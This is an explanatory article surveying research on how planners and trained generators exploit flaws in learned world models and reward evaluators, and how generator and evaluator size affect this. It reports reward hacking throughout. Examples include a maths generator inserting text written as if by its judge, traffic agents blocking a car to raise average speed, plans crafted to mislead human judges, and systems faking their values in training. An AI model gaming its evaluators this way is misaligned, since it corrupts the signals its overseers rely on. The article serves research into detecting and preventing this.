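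The horizon is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the real and predicted probability of any result, for any state and action. If δ is 1% and the tolerance, ε, is one point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 steps here. Under that rule, doubling the horizon requires cutting δ to a quarter.

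The paper's worst case shows how much a small error can matter. A robot earns a point for every step it stays in a room, and it can't come back once it leaves. One of its two actions has a 1% chance of taking it out of the room, but the world model assigns this risk to the other action. With a horizon of 100, the planner chooses the risky action and predicts a score of 100 points, but the robot gets about 50.

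The guarantee is hard to use with a learned model because δ is the worst error anywhere. A network can predict well on average and still be completely wrong in one rare state. With a one-point tolerance, that single error would reduce the safe horizon to two steps, so a low average test error does not make long plans safe. The proofs also cover only environments with finite numbers of states and actions.

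### How this differs from exploiting a reward

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, but with two reward functions in place of two world models. The new theorem covers both model exploitation and reward hacking. The paper with the new theorem also proves that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the real environment and constructing a suitable false reward.

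The reverse is not always possible. Suppose one policy always presses a red button and another always presses a blue one. If the true reward counts only red presses and the proxy counts only blue ones, the proxy reverses the policies' ranking. No world model could reverse it, because what happens after each press does not affect either policy's reward.

Reward functions and world models also differ mathematically. Doubling a reward function doubles every policy's value, and adding two reward functions adds each policy's values under them. Changing a world model has a less regular effect because it alters which states the agent reaches, and therefore which later errors matter. The probabilities in a world model must also add up to 1, whereas rewards can be any finite numbers.

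Imperfect rewards and imperfect world models differ when an agent chooses from a short list of policies. Under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect reward that distinguishes between the policies without reversing their true ranking. The paper shows that similar conditions do not guarantee an imperfect world model with this property. But in the paper's counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly, so no model is exploitable. The paper leaves open what guarantees safety on short lists in general.

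### Planning to reach impossible states

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies planners that use a generator to suggest states for the agent to reach. The generator can suggest a state that doesn't exist in the environment, or a real one that the agent can no longer reach. Unless the planner detects that a target is unreachable, it may value a plan for rewards it predicts the agent will collect after reaching that target.

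To test this, the researchers built a small grid game in which an agent has to find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster while avoiding lava. The agent can't drop either item, so after picking up the sword it can never return to a state without one. The researchers could calculate exactly which targets were reachable. About 3% of the targets the generator suggested were states that did not exist in the game, and about 5% were real states that the agent could not reach from where it was.

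They then added an evaluator that estimates the agent's distance to a target, measured in steps. It learns from the agent's past moves, using the rule that the distance from one state is one more than the distance from the next. The distance is zero at the target and infinite if the game ends somewhere else. If a target is unreachable, repeated updates raise the estimate until the planner can reject the target.

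An evaluator trained only on targets the agent had reached would have no examples of impossible ones. Half of the training examples therefore paired states with targets from the same attempt at the game, a quarter used targets from other attempts, and a quarter used the generator's suggestions. Training on the generator's suggestions is similar to retraining a reward model on outputs from the latest generator.

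Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator with three kinds of planner, using 20 training runs for each result. One of them, Skipper, connects possible targets in a graph and chooses a route through them. With the evaluator, it pursued both kinds of impossible target significantly less often and did better on new versions of the game. The researchers plot the reduction over the course of training and don't give a single percentage.

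The second planner, LEAP, searches for a sequence of intermediate targets, and one impossible target can ruin the sequence. If 8% of suggested targets were impossible, 22% of random three-target sequences would contain at least one, even before the planner selected for high scores. LEAP failed so often on the full 12-by-12 grid that the researchers used an 8-by-8 grid instead. The evaluator again reduced the number of impossible targets and improved results on new games.

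The third planner, Dyna, uses predicted steps as extra training data. When Zhao and colleagues discarded any step whose predicted result had an estimated chance of less than 5% of being reachable in one move, the agent learned significantly better.

These results show that impossible predictions can harm a planner and that rejecting them helps, at least in small games with exact answers. Zhao and colleagues argue that MuZero and Dreamer, an agent that trains on imagined experience, have the same weakness, but report no performance results for either. The added evaluator is also learned, so a planner could find impossible targets that the evaluator mistakenly accepts. Training the evaluator on the generator's suggestions reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

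### Predicted results and real ones

The most direct test for exploitation is to compare what a world model predicts for a plan or policy with what actually happens. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) did this for an agent trained inside a learned model of a ten-hero battle game. The model accurately predicted how many towers fell in its own training data, but in games the trained agent played, it predicted 1.79 times as many as actually fell.

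The model also reproduced only 17% of real stuns, which temporarily stop a hero from acting, and heroes died 2.4 times as often in real games as in the model. As training continued, the agent fought less and won fewer real games, but the decline did not show up in any measurement inside the model. This closely resembles over-optimisation in language models, except that here the errors were in the predicted events. The overestimates came from the world model before the researchers added a training loop that included real experience.

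*Rollback* (2026) found similar errors in a robot curling task. In one recorded attempt, the first stone stopped at the centre of the target. When the researchers replayed the same actions in a world model, the stone later moved to the edge in the model's prediction. Errors like this change the score of an imagined shot, and the policy then trains on that score. After the researchers updated the model with real attempts by the policy, the model's average image error over 64 episodes fell from 19.52 to 12.96. Those episodes were in the new training data, so the figures do not measure improvement on unseen shots.

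*Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans by following gradients, compared predicted and achieved returns on the task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright. The differences were quite small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers attribute this to planning only a few steps ahead and replanning after every action. This is good evidence that gradient-based planning does not always lead to serious exploitation, but it covers only one simple simulated task.

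*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, warns that policies trained inside a learned environment may exploit its flaws instead of learning useful skills. It recommends testing whether the environment's predictions look realistic, whether it ranks policies correctly, and whether training in it improves real performance. It also cites World-Gymnast, which trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a video world model. Those policies did better than ones trained by imitation alone or by reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator.

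## The dispute over whether realistic generators avoid the problem

Since 2022, AI researchers have argued about whether a generator that has learned what real images or plans look like can avoid over-optimisation. Some hold that it will not produce nonsense, even when a flawed evaluator scores nonsense highly. Critics answer that steering any generator by a learned score also favours outputs that the score overrates, and that some of these outputs look realistic.

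### Faces, and the most face-like image

The dispute began with pictures of faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival (an existential risk, or x-risk). One step in that argument is that human value is "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated this with a score for possible futures that ignored boredom. The highest-scoring future might be one perfect moment repeated again and again.

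Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but that image generators do not leave out noses. She showed eight unselected examples from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces. All looked normal, though she had once seen a face there made of neon green goo. She argued that people tend to leave out whole components when they write down their values from memory, while a system trained on many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong. In her view, such small errors may not matter much, since people's values also differ from one another.

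She treated this as a question of degree. She thought some gap would remain between the values an AI system learns and those its developers intended, but that more data should shrink it. The exception was a system that only pretends to have the intended values during training, for which the gap could be any size.

The website needs only a generator, but a system that acts on human values also needs a way to choose between outcomes. The eight faces did not test that, because nobody had picked them for a high score. Critics therefore proposed a different test, asking for the most face-like image possible.

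DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, shows roughly what happens when nothing keeps an optimised image realistic. It follows gradients to change an image's pixels step by step, strengthening a chosen signal inside an image classifier. The results are full of swirling patterns and misplaced eyes.

Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training data can produce this result. Suppose a single measurement separates faces from other images. Among faces it has a mean of 1, among other images a mean of −1, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are equally common, the correct classifier is

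log(probability of a face / probability of another image) = 2 × measurement

A typical face, at 1, gets an 88% probability of being a face. An image at 10 gets a probability extremely close to 100%, although it is nine standard deviations from the average face and almost no real face is like it. The classifier has learned how faces differ from other images, and the probability it assigns keeps rising as that difference grows, even far beyond the range of real faces.

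"Most face-like" can also mean most typical. In StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, setting all the random inputs to zero gives an ordinary-looking face. That is reasonable if the goal is a typical face, but people usually want a planner to find something better than typical. For example, nobody would choose the most probable essay as the best, because it would be very short or repetitive.

### What sampling changes

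Defenders of realistic generators accept that maximising a classifier's output gives strange images, but argue that modern image generators do not work this way. A diffusion model guided by a text prompt samples from realistic images that fit the prompt, and a diffusion planner could similarly sample from realistic plans that reach a goal.

On this account, training the generator for longer makes its plans more realistic, and training the evaluator for longer makes those plans fit the goal better. Neither change turns sampling into a search for the highest score. A developer can still get bizarre results by setting the guidance weight too high, but defenders regard that as a bad setting with a fairly mild consequence, because the unrealistic plan fails.

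They argue that the danger comes from pairing a strong generator with a weak evaluator. For example, someone might ask an image model for a happy child and get a completely realistic picture of a corpse. A planner with the same weakness would produce a plan that works but achieves the wrong outcome. They propose improving the generator and evaluator together, and testing plans in simulation before carrying them out.

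This claim is narrower than the claim that diffusion planners are safe. It implies that better generators will produce fewer unrealistic plans but will not reduce failures caused by pursuing the wrong objective.

The history of image models gives some reason to hope that evaluators can keep up with generators. Networks could recognise objects in photographs very accurately years before other networks could generate convincing photographs. If plans are similar, judging them may be easier than producing them. But the recognition results came from ordinary photographs, and the same classifiers were easily fooled by images designed to fool them.

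Defenders also ask why anyone would freeze an evaluator while still improving the generator. The faces on Grace's website came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from photographs. The two train against each other, so the evaluator kept adapting, as defenders recommend. Language-model developers, by contrast, often leave the reward model fixed to reduce the need for new human judgements.

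Whether unrealistic plans fail harmlessly depends on the task. In the earlier example of a robot with a glass, the plan to reach through a closed cupboard door was impossible, but trying to carry it out would still drive the glass into the door. A planner that replans after each action can also take a real first step because of an impossible later one.

The dispute also depends on which planners people will build. Tree search can find rare, high-value plans that a diffusion model would probably miss, but it is also better at finding errors in a world model. Defenders of realistic generators expect planners based entirely on neural networks to prevail because tree search scales poorly. If they are wrong, their argument would apply only to the weaker systems.

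### How common an exploit has to be

Guidance pushes plans towards higher scores. As the previous section showed, its ideal distribution is the same as that of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by e^(score/β). This formula shows exactly how much protection realism provides.

Call an output an exploit if the evaluator overrates it. Suppose all ordinary outputs have the same score, and the exploit scores D points higher. Then

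odds of the exploit after steering = starting odds × e^(D/β)

If the starting odds of the exploit are one in a million, it becomes as likely as everything else combined when e^(D/β) equals a million, which means D/β is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. For a planner, D/β is the guidance weight multiplied by D.

| D/β | Share of outputs if the starting odds are 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
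|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.2% | under 0.001% |
| 13.8 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 27.6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 49% |

The change is abrupt. The one-in-a-million exploit would appear in about one in 46 outputs at a D/β of 10, and in nearly all of them at 20. Making the exploit a million times rarer only doubles the D/β at which it makes up about half of outputs, from 13.8 to 27.6.

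The evaluator's mistake does not have to be large either. With β at 0.1, which Stiennon and colleagues used for one of their summary generators, the exploit needs to score only 1.38 points higher than an ordinary output. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that lead corresponds to a predicted 80% chance that people would prefer the exploit.

These figures describe the ideal generator, which real training may never reach. A generator that came to use a one-in-a-million exploit in half its outputs would move about 6.2 nats from its starting point, but the summary generator with β at 0.1 moved only 3.8. Either no such exploit existed for most posts, or training did not find it.

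A weaker search is less likely to find an exploit. Suppose a generator produces an exploit once in a million samples, and someone generates 10,000 faces and keeps the one that a face classifier rates highest. The chance that the batch contains an exploit is only 1%, so the result should still be a face. With a million samples, the chance is 63%. The risk is harder to bound for gradient guidance, because it adjusts each plan towards a higher score during generation and doesn't rely on an exploit turning up by chance.

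A better generator can raise or lower these starting odds. If the exploit is visual noise or an impossible movement, a more realistic generator will produce it less often, so defenders are right that realism helps in such cases. Lowering the odds from one in a million to one in a trillion would keep the exploit from appearing at most settings in the table.

Some exploits are common in the real world, though. People write confident answers that are wrong, flattering answers that readers like, and proposals that hide their drawbacks. These outputs are realistic, so an accurate generator produces them about as often as they appear in its training data. If one answer in a thousand to a difficult question is persuasive but false, and the evaluator overrates it, steering needs a D/β of only 6.9 to make such answers half of the output. A poor generator might be unable to write such an answer at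 all.

The realism term measures how typical an output is, and a typical output can still be bad. As generators improve, the formula predicts fewer absurd exploits and a larger share of believable ones. This agrees with the defenders' prediction about which failures are dangerous. It does not support their claim that these failures are unrelated to optimisation, because multiplication by e^(D/β) produces both kinds of exploit.

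### Unusual goals

Defenders can fairly object that exact conditioning is gentler than adding a raw reward. Suppose the evaluator gives each plan a probability of meeting the goal, and the planner samples plans in proportion to

probability of the plan × probability that it meets the goal

The second factor can never exceed 1, so no plan can get the very large boost that an unlimited reward allows. How well this works depends on how rare success is. For example, an evaluator might give 1 to every plan that meets the goal, 0 to nearly every other plan, and 1 by mistake to one plan in a million.

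| Plans that really meet the goal | Sampled plans that only fool the evaluator |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Conditioning works very well with this evaluator for an ordinary goal, but if the generator would almost never reach the goal unaided, most of the plans that seem to succeed actually fail. This happens even though the calculation does not maximise a score, so sampling alone does not protect a planner with an ambitious goal.

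Critics also argue that penalising unusual outputs works well for faces because the training data contains many of them. They predict that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then guided by a face classifier, would produce strange faces or none, though they report no experiment testing this. If they are right, keeping a planner close to familiar plans limits what it can achieve, while letting it move away from them weakens the protection the penalty provides.

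The defenders answer that the generator can be retrained on plans it has tried in its own world model. This makes new kinds of plan familiar to it, so the planner is no longer restricted to what people have done. The defenders concede that retraining biases the generator towards plans the evaluator scores highly, but they expect developers to correct for this.

Repeated rounds of mild steering can make a rare exploit common. Suppose each round has a D/β of 3, which multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 20. One round would raise a one-in-a-million exploit to about one in 50,000. But if developers train each new generator on the previous round's steered plans, these increases compound. After five rounds the total D/β is 15, and the exploit makes up 77% of the output, although each generator stayed close to the one before it. Fresh judgements between rounds could prevent this if they catch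 the exploit.

### When people cannot tell

Training the evaluator more helps only if its labels are right. People can recognise a face almost perfectly, so the comparison with faces relies on nearly perfect labels. Few people could judge as confidently whether a complicated plan would leave the world better off.

People may misjudge plans for two separate reasons. A bad outcome can be made to look good to them, as with the robot hand that seemed to hold an object. They may also be unable to predict whether a plan leads to a good outcome, even if they would recognise that outcome when they saw it. A larger evaluator may only copy their mistakes more accurately.

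The search can then favour plans that create a false impression. Critics add that if a problem is hard enough, predicting what would satisfy a human judge might be easier for a model than solving the problem.

Defenders suggest testing plans in a closed simulation, where a system cannot affect the people judging it. Judges then have more time and can see a plan's consequences, but the test is limited by how accurately the simulation reproduces those consequences and how well the judges understand them.

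A planner's mistakes can also be more serious than an image generator's. When an image generator produces a face of green goo, the user can reload the page, and the developer can add the mistake to the next round of training. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent for a website, but a planner that made a million important decisions at that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. If that failure were irreversible, the developer would have no chance to retrain the planner.

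Planning may also cause a larger shift away from the training data, because a capable planner changes the world it is planning in. Defenders reply that this is mostly conjecture and that developers can retrain the evaluator as conditions change. Both sides agree that a fixed evaluator becomes less reliable, but they disagree about whether its errors will show up early enough, and with little enough damage, for people to correct them.

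Grace's comparison is most convincing for outcomes that people can judge quickly and correct afterwards. For those outcomes, it is good evidence that a complicated concept can be learned from examples. It gives much less support for trusting a learned score in a long search over plans whose results nobody has seen.

### What happens to image models trained on a score

Experiments on image models can test part of the dispute directly. Developers have trained text-to-image generators to raise scores from learned reward models, and by 2023 some of these methods used a single model of human preferences. This training changes the generator's weights, so it optimises more strongly than the guidance in an ordinary image request.

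Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, describe the usual failure as a reward that rises while people find the images worse or the images contain undesirable visual patterns. To show how different evaluators react, they trained a generator to raise only its score from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. They also tracked three learned scores not used in training, called ICT, HPS and HP. ICT is related to how well the image matches the prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preferences.

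| Score | Accuracy in predicting people's choices | Change after 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (optimised) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, the CLIP score improved while the other scores barely fell. Over the last 100 steps, it rose by only another 0.7 points, while HP fell by a further 3.4. A developer watching only the CLIP score would have seen steady progress.

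ICT and HP are about equally good at predicting people's choices between ordinary images, yet they moved in opposite directions. Each may have measured a real change, if the images matched their prompts better but looked worse. Or ICT may have shared some of CLIP's errors. The table does not show which explanation is correct, because all four scores come from learned models, not from people who looked at the images.

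This looks more like a loss of visual quality than a realistic picture of the wrong thing. CLIP rewards a match with the prompt, so training against it is unlikely to replace a happy child with a corpse, but it may well make the child look strange. If an evaluator rewarded only attractiveness, the generator could instead produce beautiful images that don't match the prompt. The kind of failure depends on both the generator and what the evaluator doesn't measure.

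The result counts against the broad claim that diffusion models do not degrade when developers optimise them harder, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about sampling. The basic training objective that Ba and colleagues describe contains the reward and a constant, with no term that keeps images realistic. Defenders would say that this setup removes what protects a diffusion model.

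Ba and colleagues report that images differ only slightly from normal ones in the early stages of the failure, and that training is difficult to rescue once the failure is advanced. "Unrealistic" therefore covers a range, from images that anyone would reject to images that pass a casual check. Ba and colleagues collected examples of early damage for each reward model and had GPT-4o look for similar signs during training. When GPT-4o finds them, the system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

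They also report that reward models that predict people's choices less accurately are more prone to this failure. This fits the defenders' emphasis on the evaluator, but it does not show that an accurate evaluator is safe under unlimited optimisation pressure, because the researchers measured accuracy on existing datasets of good images.

Ba and colleagues attribute another part of the problem to differences between prompts. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores varied from prompt to prompt. If the highest-scoring good image for one prompt gets 0.8 and training keeps pushing towards 1, the generator can only raise its score further by exploiting the evaluator. They blame the use of a single target for all prompts, but in the objective as they write it, the target is a constant, which does not affect the direction of training. The more basic problem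 is that nothing in the objective stops the generator from pushing the score higher.

Their own method sets a separate target for each prompt, using images that no other sample beats on every score. In the offline version, the generator produces these images before training, so the targets are scores that its samples have already reached. People preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons, which shows that tuning a generator on learned scores can work well. Even so, only 17.1% of images improved on all four scores.

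In planning, Lee and Choi's 2025 results also point to a loss of realism. Guided plans drifted away from recorded behaviour, and pulling them back improved performance. Both kinds of experiment make it easy to notice unrealistic outputs, but they are not well suited to finding a realistic plan that judges rate highly and that causes harm later. Both sides of the dispute consider this the more dangerous failure.

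### Whether agents should aim for high evaluations

Another argument, which departs from the setup both sides accept, is that developers should not build agents whose purpose is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, however good the evaluator is. The usual example is an AI system meant to make diamonds.

In one design, the agent searches for plans that an evaluator predicts will produce many diamonds. If some plan would get a huge score by exploiting an error in the evaluator, that plan meets the agent's search criterion. To succeed, the designers have to make the agent pursue high scores and also make the scores reliable for every plan it can consider.

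In the alternative design, training produces an agent whose choices depend directly on whether an action will lead to diamonds. The agent may use estimates, which may be wrong, but it would not choose a plan merely because the plan raises an estimate. It also has a reason to check its reasoning, because a mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds. Similarly, a person looking for friends does not usually search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of friendliness.

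Human feedback could in principle produce the second kind of agent. A simulated robot trained on people's ratings can learn to do a backflip without learning anything about the ratings. The evaluator shapes the robot's behaviour during training but plays no part when it does backflips afterwards.

Another part of the argument is that a sensible agent would not consider every possible plan. An exhaustive search wastes effort and exposes the agent's judgement to the most misleading plans imaginable. A capable agent could choose which plans are worth thinking about and never come across most of the exploits.

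The main objection is that this comparison unfairly favours the second agent, because it assumes a flawed evaluator in one design and correctly learned values in the other. Training can also instil the wrong values. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to seek the coin or simply to run right. The two behaviours look identical until someone moves the coin. An agent with slightly wrong values would pursue them as persistently as the first agent pursues high ratings, and people might be just as badly off.

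On this objection, a fair comparison has to include the people as well as the machine. The first agent cannot fool a perfect evaluator. If the evaluator and the learned values are both imperfect, either design can fail, and it is hard to describe a disaster for one that has no close counterpart for the other. The designs should be judged by their outcomes, whatever the agent "cares" about internally.

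An explicit evaluator may even have an advantage, because its designers do not have to decide in advance whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires. The evaluator can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them work out which they want, or to one that makes the evaluator harder to fool. The reply is that such a plan must outscore every plan that tricks the evaluator, because an agent that maximises the rating will choose a trick if it scores higher.

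Part of the disagreement becomes clearer if the evaluator is split into two components, one that predicts a plan's outcome and one that scores that outcome. An agent that aims for a high rating benefits from errors in either component that raise its rating. An agent that wants the real outcome to score well has a reason to correct prediction errors, because a good outcome that is only predicted is no use to it. But it would still exploit errors in how the second component scores real outcomes.

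An agent that does not search for high ratings can still over-optimise while it is learning. Training can make a policy exploit its evaluator even if the policy does not know about the evaluator or want a high rating. In the Atari experiments with frozen reward models, the agents' updates reinforced whatever the reward model overrated. An agent will not learn an exploit it never encounters, which supports the case for the second design, but long training gives it many chances to encounter one.

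A guided diffusion planner falls between the two designs. It uses an explicit evaluator, but its generator limits which plans it is likely to produce. Raising the guidance weight moves the planner closer to the first design and puts more optimisation pressure on the evaluator.

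## How the relative size of generator and evaluator changes the risk

Both sides of the dispute over realistic generators worry about pairing a strong generator with a weak evaluator. If the danger comes from the gap in strength, developers need a stronger evaluator for every stronger generator, but if it comes from the evaluator's own mistakes, one good evaluator could serve generators of many sizes. Experiments since 2022 provide evidence on this question, though their results are hard to compare because "size" and "danger" each have several meanings.

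### What "size" and "worse" can mean

Researchers usually report a model's size as its number of parameters, which is only loosely related to how well it judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models as judges of medical answers, comparing their verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models. A judge with 20 billion parameters agreed with the majority on 90.4% of individual checks. Another with 30 billion agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it accepted answers that the three models rejected.

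Accuracy on test examples is a more direct measure of an evaluator than its size, but those examples usually come from generators that nobody has yet optimised against it. The amount of training data also matters, since Gao and colleagues' larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to become useful.

A larger generator could start exploiting an evaluator sooner, exploit it more severely, or peak at a lower true quality, and any of these could happen without the others. Suppose a small generator starts with a true quality of 0 and peaks at 1.0 after 300 training steps, while a large one starts at 0.6 and peaks at 1.3 after 150. The large generator peaks sooner and improves less, but its peak quality is higher. A developer who can detect the peak should choose the large generator, but one who always trains for 500 steps might do better with the small one.

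### Two accounts of what matters

On the gap account, the risk depends on how far the generator's ability exceeds the evaluator's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". A stronger generator might find errors in the evaluator's judgements that a weaker one would miss, or write arguments the evaluator cannot follow well enough to check.

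On the evaluator account, the risk depends on the evaluator's mistakes. If it accepts many fluent wrong answers, even a weak generator will soon learn to write them, so using a stronger generator adds little risk.

Kenton and colleagues trained a generator similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that level, soon passed it, peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, almost all the generator's solutions contained text written as if by the judge or another reviewer. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the generator learned more quickly to exploit it.

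Both accounts predict this result, because weakening the evaluator makes its judgements worse and also widens the gap between it and the generator. Any experiment that changes only the evaluator has the same problem, including Gao and colleagues' measurements of how over-optimisation varies with reward model size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model led to the best style-adjusted scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat requests. With the smallest, the generator raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. These results show that better evaluators help, but cannot show whether an evaluator has to improve as the generator does.

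Changing only the generator is more informative, because the gap account predicts that a larger generator will exploit the same evaluator sooner or more deeply, while the evaluator account predicts little difference. A stronger design varies both the generator and the evaluator, so researchers can compare pairings with similar gaps but different evaluators.

### Larger generators with the same evaluator

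In 2022 Gao and colleagues optimised two generators, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although the researchers had expected the larger generator to over-optimise substantially faster. The difference between the proxy and gold rewards, which measures how much the reward model overrated the outputs, was also nearly the same. The larger generator began with better answers and improved less.

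The researchers saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller generator had less than half as many parameters as this evaluator and the larger had twice as many, so whether the generator was larger than the evaluator made no visible difference. The larger generator also moved fewer nats in the same number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation that treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference. The original generator supplies the starting probabilities, and the evaluator's scores are the evidence that adjusts them. A score multiplies an output's starting probability by e^(score/β), a factor that does not depend on the generator's size. Both generators had first learned to imitate the same human answers, and a larger generator may simply imitate them more accurately.

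If exploits are equally common under both generators at the start, each generator has to move the same number of nats from its starting distribution to produce only exploits. The explanation would not hold if the larger generator wrote exploits more often at the start, or could write some that the smaller one could not.

The researchers caution that they tested only two generator sizes, so they could have missed a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

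Mahmoud and colleagues have since tested a wider range of generators, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A judge checked each answer to a medical question against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The reward was the weighted share of these criteria that the judge considered met. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is fairly weak for this task, and three leading models provided a stricter check.

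To measure exploitation, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share that all three stricter judges rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance. For generators of every size, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points over training. The larger generators still reached higher scores from the stricter judges.

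Larger generators also showed no sign of peaking sooner. The stricter judges' scores were highest at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter generator, step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model and step 400 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Step 400 was the largest generator's last checkpoint, so that model may not have peaked at all.

Changing the judge had a much clearer effect. When training used a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the stricter judges rejected only 15–21% of newly accepted criteria, and this share did not trend upwards. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the generator trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement. The researchers tried the strong judge only with the 7-billion-parameter generator. They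 also trained each combination only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Smaller gains for larger generators

A larger generator can also benefit less from training even if it doesn't exploit its evaluator more. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained generators of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The larger generators improved less when the reward model's size was fixed.

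Even the smallest generator improved only modestly, from an average of 50.7 to 52.3 on five benchmarks, after PPO training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four sampled answers per prompt. Training rewards kept rising after most of the improvement in benchmark scores had occurred, which suggests that some of the later increase in reward did not reflect better answers.

However, a smaller gain can have several causes. A generator that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve, and its answers may be closer in quality and therefore harder to rank. Hou and colleagues also found that best-of-n selection improved results much more than training did. The reward model could pick out better answers than the trained generator usually produced, so the reward model's mistakes were not the only limit on the gain from training. The results imply diminishing returns from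 a fixed evaluator, but they do not show that larger generators over-optimise it more.

### When larger generators did worse

The clearest evidence that more capable agents can do more harm comes from hand-written rewards. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. Depending on the task, the largest network had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine tasks, and in four of these it dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

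In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten journeys but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks steered their car from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could join. The many cars already on the motorway kept moving quickly, so average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no warning of this.

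Larger networks did not always do worse on the true reward. In one version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded an agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually steered better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. But some agents found a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level while the game kept running.

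These agents started untrained, and a larger network could learn strategies that a smaller one could not. Gao and colleagues' two generators had both been trained on large amounts of text and the same human answers, so both could probably write many of the same exploits from the start. This may explain why size mattered in one set of experiments and not in the other. Pan and colleagues' proxies were also fixed formulas, so the results provide little evidence on whether a better learned evaluator would have prevented the failures.

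Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found mixed effects with learned judges. They trained generators of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The generator repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge chose the better one, and the researchers updated the generator with DPO. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

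The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained on how Reddit users had voted on stories. Its choices provided the labels for the smaller judges. It also compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess.

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger generators' ratings peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320. The two smallest peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded run. The largest generator still had the highest peak. With an answer-only judge of the same size, larger generators simply reached higher ratings.

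The reasoning judge's disadvantage also grew with the generator. In peak rating, the answer-only judge trailed by 35 points with the smallest generator, then led by 113, 135 and 302 points as the generator grew. This seems to support the gap account, but under that account a larger reasoning judge should have closed the difference. With the generator fixed at 4 billion parameters, the answer-only judge's lead did not decline steadily as both judges grew from 0.6 to 14 billion. It was 41, 145, 135, 41 and 269 points.

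The early peak is also hard to interpret because Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps. A larger generator might exploit the judge more readily, or it might just change more with each step. Their surviving KL measurements are too incomplete to show which explanation is right, and they do not claim to know the cause.

### A judge can be useful beyond the generator's size

Raychev and colleagues found that evaluators larger than the generator still helped, which suggests that an evaluator has to do more than keep up with the generator. The table gives the average of each run's five highest gold ratings for the leading combinations.

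| Generator | Judge | Type of judge | Gold Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 billion | Answer only | 1645 |
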